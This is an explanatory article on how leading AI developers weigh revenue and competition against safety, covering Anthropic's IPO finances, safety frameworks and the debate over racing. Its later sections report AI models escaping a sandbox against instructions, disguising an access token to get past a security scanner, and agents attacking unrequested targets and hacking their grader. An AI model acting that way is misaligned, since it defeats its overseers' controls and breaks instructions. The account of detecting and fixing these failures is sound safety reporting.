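# How leading AI companies weigh commercial growth against safety and social impact

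## The companies, their money and what the two labels mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached. Arguments about how such companies should behave focus mostly on five American ones: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

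Some of these companies compete hard to sell their models while warning that later versions could do great harm. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in stock-market paperwork that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Defenders argue that careful companies need to be at the front to influence how the technology develops. Critics answer that commercial growth gradually makes companies less careful, or that private companies should not be making the choice at all.

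### What a frontier developer sells, and why it costs so much

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to generate text, code or images piece by piece. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or use it free, sometimes with advertising. Businesses mostly connect their own software to the model and pay by the token. They also buy agents, which are models that carry out jobs with many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing bugs.

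Agents use far more tokens than conversation does. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, highlights a comparison from Anthropic's prospectus. In the third quarter of 2026, users on Anthropic's plan for large organisations who did not use Claude Code, its programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan spent about 20 times as much.

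The costs fall into two parts, the first of which is training. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts its parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7,600 years, and 100,000 such chips would need about four weeks. These are round numbers for illustration, and they leave out the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

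Serving the finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token. Each answer costs little, but the company bears that cost every time, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. The industry calls all this computing capacity "compute". *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that compute was Anthropic's largest expense in the first half of 2026, at $8.95 billion of about $17 billion in operating expenses, compared with $3.15 billion for staff.

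### Two sets of rules

Frontier developers write rules about the dangers of their products in two kinds of document, which people often confuse. One is the safety framework, which binds the company. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" one of the policy's thresholds, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this means the company's AI may soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

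A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model, and a company typically enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts. A customer can break the usage policy even with a model that passed every test in the safety framework. The company writes both documents and can change them unless a law or contract prevents it.

### From a nonprofit to a product race

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Donations could not cover the growing cost of computing power, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money in return for a capped share of any profits.

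In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman had clashed personally. These former employees were recalling the dispute years later, and the people on each side of it now run competing companies. It is better established that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

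OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and created a mass market. Google and Anthropic released chatbots in 2023. Meta began giving outsiders access to its models' weights (the trained parameters), and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board long before, started xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI. Anthropic's revenue illustrates how quickly the business then grew. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

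### Where the money stands

Anthropic went public in November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale totaled about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 19 November, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) reports that they were 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

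Published values for Anthropic differ widely, even for the same day. On 3 December the French site ABC Bourse, in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), put the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, while the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), put it at $1.57 trillion. The share prices in the two reports differ by only about 3%, so the rest of the gap must come from the number of shares. Dividing value by price gives about 18 billion shares for the first report and 13 billion for the second. The larger number matches the "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that employees and investors have a right to but do not yet hold. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) uses that count to value the company at the offer price.

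Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without stock-based pay and the charitable charges, its operating margin was 15%. Its net losses were much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, mostly because, under an accounting rule, the recorded cost of notes convertible into shares rose with the company's value.

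Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses, roughly 80% according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Usage-based sales also made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, but that is a different measure, because subscriptions, the other 20%, include company plans as well as individual ones. About 48% of revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to 极客公园's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic counts its payments to such partners as a sales expense, so its revenue includes their cut.

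Anthropic also has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as running over the next two decades. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion together, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Franzen notes that much of Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, comes without any long-term commitment from customers. So far, revenue has grown faster than its spending on compute. Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

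OpenAI is still private, and what the public knows about its finances comes largely from leaks. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini relays. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The figure is a projection that combines what OpenAI earns from active subscriptions with a forecast of a year's usage based on recent data, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The research firm Sacra estimates Anthropic's revenue at $80 billion on a comparable yearly basis at the end of October, but the two companies may not count sales through partners in the same way.

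OpenAI answers that it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. It is adding income from advertising and cybersecurity products. It also spends far more than it earns. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, and Forlini cites a forecast that it will burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, with $130 billion on its balance sheet. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has since sought another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking more at a higher valuation, and had not closed the round by early December. It plans to list its shares in 2027.

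Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can draw on larger businesses. Most of the revenue at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, comes from advertising, so their total revenue is a poor measure of what their models earn. Google and SpaceX also supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus computing clusters, according to the investment site inter.capital, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. The SpaceX contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

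| Company | Ownership and value | Main source of income | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed; about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading | Business customers, mostly paying by use | About $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute |
| OpenAI | Private; $852 billion in March 2026 | Subscriptions and business use, with growing advertising | No full public accounts; forecast to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 |
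| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Parent company, chiefly advertising | Runs its own data centres; sells capacity to Anthropic |
| Meta | Listed; somewhat above $1.5 trillion in November 2026, going by Inquisitr | Advertising | Builds its own data centres |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, worth about $1.95 trillion in November 2026 according to ABC News | Parent company, which also rents out computing clusters | Colossus clusters; rents capacity to Anthropic |

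The companies also differ in how many people they reach. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. Anthropic can therefore grow very large without most of the public ever using Claude, while an advertising business needs a big audience.

Sums of this size give every developer a reason to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that developers must keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. Anthropic's accounts show signs of this pressure. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But this pressure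 alone is not evidence that a company has skipped a test or released something it should have held back.

### "Safety-oriented" and "commercially driven"

People often label these companies as either safety-oriented or commercially driven. A safety-oriented company gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for existing, while a commercially driven one centres its stated aims and its decisions on products, users and revenue. The labels overlap. Anthropic describes itself as safety-oriented and took in $17 billion in three months, while OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now sells advertising. Every frontier developer needs paying customers or a rich parent company, so being commercially driven is a matter of degree.

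The first label starts as a company's description of itself, which outsiders may not accept. On the morning of the share sale, Daniela Amodei spoke of Anthropic's "safety-first" culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Neither remark is strong evidence, since Amodei was addressing the stock market and Adler was passing on other people's opinions.

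A company may look cautious on one part of the scale and commercial on another, so it helps to break the scale into features that an outsider can check. Stated purpose is the easiest feature to find and to claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which the company must balance against its stockholders' financial interests. But a prospectus is also a sales document. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this one plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound like a normal business.

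A company's source of income determines whose departure would hurt it. Companies that sell advertising earn more from a large and attentive audience, while those that sell by the token earn more when businesses use their models heavily. Funding from a parent company can ease the pressure to earn money quickly, for as long as the parent's own plans allow. Control is separate from income. At Anthropic, for instance, a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on other matters.

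The remaining features concern a company's conduct. Conditions for release are the tests a model has to pass before customers get it. It matters who runs these tests and whether a failure has ever delayed a launch. Refused uses are the sales a company turns down, and they are more informative when the customer is large and the refusal is expensive. Political aims cover the laws a company supports or resists and the candidates it funds. A company can call for regulation in public while funding opponents of regulation, so an observer needs to check its political spending as well as its public statements.

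## The case for building carefully while competing

Anthropic's leaders argue that a company worried about AI should help build it and earn a lot of money doing so. They reason that other developers will build powerful AI whether or not a cautious company takes part, and that a cautious company with one of the best models can do better safety research, set practices that rivals copy and get governments to listen to it. Training such models costs billions of dollars, so the company needs revenue.

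Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, hopes for what he calls a "race to the top". He is responding to an older worry about a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might. Careful testing takes time, and a company that does it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic hopes to reverse this incentive. If customers, recruits and lawmakers reward the safer company, rivals have a selfish reason to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

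### Would others build it anyway?

Anthropic has described its strategy as a "calculated bet" in a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quoted in 2025. The company reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", then "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". Its CEO, Dario Amodei, adds that staying out could leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

OpenAI and Google had large language models before Anthropic sold anything, and Anthropic could not have stopped them by staying out. But much of the danger depends on when powerful AI arrives, and a company that brings it forward by a year leaves everyone a year less for safety work. The belief that others will build it anyway also becomes partly self-fulfilling once several companies act on it, because each gives the others a reason to feel unable to stop.

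A careful company's entry into the race helps only if it lowers risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, the leading developer would cause a disaster with a probability of 20%. A careful newcomer would cause one with a probability of 15%, and has a one-in-three chance of reaching dangerous capabilities first. Its presence lowers the overall risk by a third of five points, or about 1.7 points. If the extra competition leaves everyone less time and raises each company's risk by two points, the overall risk ends up slightly higher than it was without the newcomer, even though the newcomer is the safest company. If the newcomer's example also lowers its rivals' risk by one point, the overall risk ends up slightly lower. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who share Anthropic's fears can still disagree about whether it should exist.

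### Safety research on the best models

The research argument goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and can gain abilities suddenly, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous systems.

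In the forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commenter used the point about sudden abilities to argue for a pause in scaling. Models had been almost unable to add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size took them to about 80% accuracy. If nobody can predict such jumps, the commenter said, a prudent company would stop scaling until it had worked out how the last set of abilities emerged.

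Amodei now argues that a pause in 2023 would have gained little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer a great deal to study, and wants the industry to slow down and study them. His argument supports the claim that researchers need strong models, but it weakens the case for hurrying to train stronger ones.

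A researcher may also not need to work for a competitor. Amodei's plan would place embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, in every frontier company. They would still lack a developer's control over what the company builds. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grant-making organisation to help design Claude's character, a job that exists only where someone is building Claude.

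### Do rivals copy Anthropic?

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, complained in his notes on the 2023 essay that Anthropic had not explained why other developers would take any notice of its safety work. The spread of safety frameworks partly answers this. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025.

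The order fits a race to the top, but companies faced other pressures too. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea and was urging every developer to adopt it. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic's example is therefore a plausible cause of OpenAI's framework, which came three months later, but a weaker explanation for Meta's and xAI's, which came as the deadline arrived. Anthropic may still have helped by showing governments that a company could write such a document.

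Anthropic was not clearly the first to adopt risk reports and outside testing. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described dangers the company had found and tests by outside evaluators. Anthropic's essay from the same month described independent evaluation as something the company planned to do. The same evaluators had also tested an early version of Claude, so neither company obviously copied the other.

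Embedded evaluators are the most recent case. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI followed quickly enough to suggest imitation, but it also had its own reason. A swarm of its agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading their work.

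Some of Anthropic's critics accept that it has influenced its rivals. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but says the company has probably led some competitors to improve their safety practices in ways they otherwise would not have. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning, credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency. Zarkesh also describes how OpenAI went first in publishing figures on how well its base models predict text. Developers normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI released them in November with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

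A large company can also influence rivals through the law, which binds even those that would never copy it. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, and argued for a stronger version. But a company can use the same influence to seek weaker rules. In October 2026 a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some of what it wants.

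### From near the front to the front

A company needs money to train frontier models, but it is less clear whether it can get that money without racing competitors. Safety researchers need a strong model, though not necessarily the best one, while customers can switch to whichever model is best.

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In the 2023 forum discussion, one participant recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. Others praised its restraint over Claude. One guessed, with 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Whether or not that happened, news of an unreleased model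 can reach a competitor.

Anthropic did not keep this distance. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's argument that the company's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. An impression is weaker than a written promise, but Zarkesh describes a similar shift. In that account, Anthropic was first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable.

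The prospectus gives a commercial reason for the last step. On Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that the company will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic can no longer fund its safety research while staying slightly behind its rivals.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic also argues that caution brings in customers, and its prospectus presents a reputation for safety as an attraction for businesses. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this could work because many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses value. By June 2026, more than 1,000 corporate clients were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, according to MediaPost.

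Those sales have other possible explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which could have helped a less cautious company too. The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test. OpenAI's agents had just caused the most discussed safety failure of the year, so if the market rewarded safety, customers should have moved toward Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the practical quality of their models. One quarter proves little, especially as the incident did minimal economic damage, but customers seem to have cared more about performance than safety.

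Under "zero data retention", a developer keeps no copy of what a business customer types or receives. Stored records help developers detect misuse, but customers with confidential material often want none kept. Anthropic decided to drop the option, then reversed its decision. Zarkesh sees the reversal as a case of a safety policy giving way to competitive pressure.

Safety probably sells where it overlaps with reliability, since a business will pay for an agent that does not delete its files. But the business gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and it loses if the filter also blocks its own legitimate biology work. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that have cost Anthropic most commercially. For the catastrophic risks that led to Anthropic's founding, customer demand therefore gives much weaker support for a race to the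 top, and rivals would need some other reason to follow.

A reputation for safety also carries risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

### The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race

Zarkesh has come to doubt that the world is better off because Anthropic exists. By Zarkesh's account, the company advanced the frontier and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. It also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast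 as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

Zarkesh also thinks the strategy makes cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies staying ahead partly by its distrust of the alternatives, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors. The more they trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be to defend their own acceleration. But any agreement to slow down would leave room for judgement, so each company would have to trust the others to keep to its spirit. Outsiders cannot easily check the staff's motives, but Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and reports having reasoned this way.

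Amodei defends competing on the grounds that it gives Anthropic more influence. He wrote in October that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. It is also fair to ask who started the race, since OpenAI, not Anthropic, created the mass market with ChatGPT. That excuse was stronger in 2023, when Anthropic was following, but it is a poor defence now that Anthropic sells some of the strongest models.

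### Conduct and stated beliefs

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, objects on different grounds. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he begins with AI leaders' own argument that superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, but that nobody can stop the race and they can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether this makes building the technology moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the task must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*", which requires more than being somewhat more careful than a rival.

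He also accuses Amodei of evasion. In a September interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei brought up the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

Amodei was blunter in an essay that month. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and called for the whole industry to slow down. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These are attempts to change the circumstances, though Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond letting in evaluators.

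In 2023, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said it should always act as though that scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the forum discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's collective view was split almost evenly between optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic one. Critics can reasonably ask what evidence has since justified each larger model.

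In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine examples of conduct that seemed to contradict Anthropic's mission, and Amodei responded publicly. Mowshowitz presents both sides.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing to speed up its own research | Ordinary business, and earlier than his call to slow down |
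| A revised safety framework without the promise to slow or stop alone; a second, weaker framework with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

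Amodei also listed costly decisions that favoured safety. Besides SB 53 and the biological safeguards, they include delaying the release of the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

Much of this disagreement is about the strategy rather than hypocrisy. Anyone who accepts that influence requires a place at the frontier will expect chips, computing deals and rapid research. Amodei says that much of what Calvin complains about follows from this theory, which Anthropic has held for years. But if a theory justifies every competitive step, outsiders cannot tell when the company has stopped following it. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety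 lets it favour its business aggressively. The letter and the draft bill are more damaging than the computing deals, because Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier without either.

### The break with former allies

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how people's money and careers can help others most. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, and its leaders have distanced it somewhat from the movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Daniela Amodei calling effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term". It also notes that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known funding organisations and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

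The break became public in the autumn of 2026. Coxon resigned in September, and the leaked bill angered safety advocates in October. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building systems that "put safety and humans at the center".

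Other critics never shared Anthropic's priorities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, thinks the company has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm. She calls its safety image a "veneer" in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The same article notes that criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data.

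Not everyone who worries about AI shares the views of the protesters and critics. Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the risks of AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025, and Zarkesh still thinks the company could do a great deal of good. But the critics' and protesters' public opposition weakens one part of Anthropic's case. The company expected its position to give it authority when it spoke to governments about safety, but lawmakers now also hear from people with similar fears, some of them former employees, who want the government to restrain Anthropic itself.

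## The case for fast growth and wide release

Many of Anthropic's rivals, along with the chipmaker Nvidia and some advisers to the White House, think that holding AI back is riskier than Anthropic acknowledges. They argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths and lost income, that people discover a system's faults by using it, and that wide access keeps a few companies from holding all the power. They also expect that unsafe products will lose customers and that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Few of them make all of these arguments, and their businesses differ widely.

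### Who argues for what

OpenAI relies on iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps so that real use reveals faults and society can adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because experience with each system makes the next one safer.

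Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries more about who controls AI. His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and a superintelligent personal agent for everyone. Meta became known in AI for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. But it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a proprietary model, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta now combines open and proprietary releases. In August it opened the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models that Fortune (2026) describes as small enough for a laptop. It also promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

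Google has said since 2023 that a company can be "bold and responsible" at once. It keeps its Gemini models closed and gives away smaller ones called Gemma. Safety work that also improves the product serves both aims, but they conflict when a test needs longer than the launch schedule allows. The slogan doesn't settle whether the company should then delay the launch or cut the test short.

SpaceXAI stands out for its views on speech. Elon Musk has long complained that rival chatbots are too politically correct, and he promotes the company's chatbot, Grok, as "maximally truth-seeking". A developer has some power over public debate when it filters lawful opinions, and also when it chooses which filters to remove.

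Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar" who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, favours "permissionless innovation", in which developers need no approval before releasing something. He discusses the idea and America's long-term advantage with the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, in *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026).

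Those who hold these positions often stand to profit from them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that open models are also cheap, which could leave customers more to spend on hardware. *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) links Huang's latest defence of open weights to the continued relevance of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

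But income doesn't explain everything. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July, even though they sell mostly closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that week that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). However, supporting the letter required little of them, since it obliged nobody to publish a model.

### What a delay costs

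Amodei makes this argument as forcefully as any of his opponents. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Zuckerberg also expects AI to speed up the project he and his wife started to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, though he and Amodei disagree about what a delay would achieve.

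Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, about as many as cancer causes now. Postponing that by a year would mean 10 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Anyone who thinks the risk is also zero after 2030 would see no safety benefit to offset the deaths caused by delay.

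The calculation also assumes that a year's delay to AI means a year's delay to cures. The real delay is probably shorter, because a new drug still needs years of trials and scientists can keep using existing models while developers work on the safety of the next one.

The evidence on income is weaker. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks credits AI with "a lot of" the 172,000 jobs that the US economy added in May 2026, but one month's total does not show how much of the hiring was due to AI rather than other causes.

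### Which faults real use can correct

OpenAI's best evidence for iterative deployment comes from a deployment inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results publicly.

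In another task, a security scanner blocked the model for carrying an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran. Earlier tests had not detected this kind of behaviour because they were designed for models that give up sooner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long jobs and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. In replays of some earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

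This is a good argument for gradual exposure, but a weaker one for wide release, because monitored use inside the company was enough to find these faults. Millions of customers would try uses that employees never would, but they would also suffer the failures.

Some harms are easy to correct after release. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. This harm was easy to correct because the offensive posts were public and staff could change the model's instructions within hours.

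Information is much harder to take back. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's contest entry, but other participants had already copied the method, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. That leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled instructions for making a pathogen either. Learning from release also fails when nobody notices the harm, such as a slow effect on users' mental health, or when the next model is much more capable than the last. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

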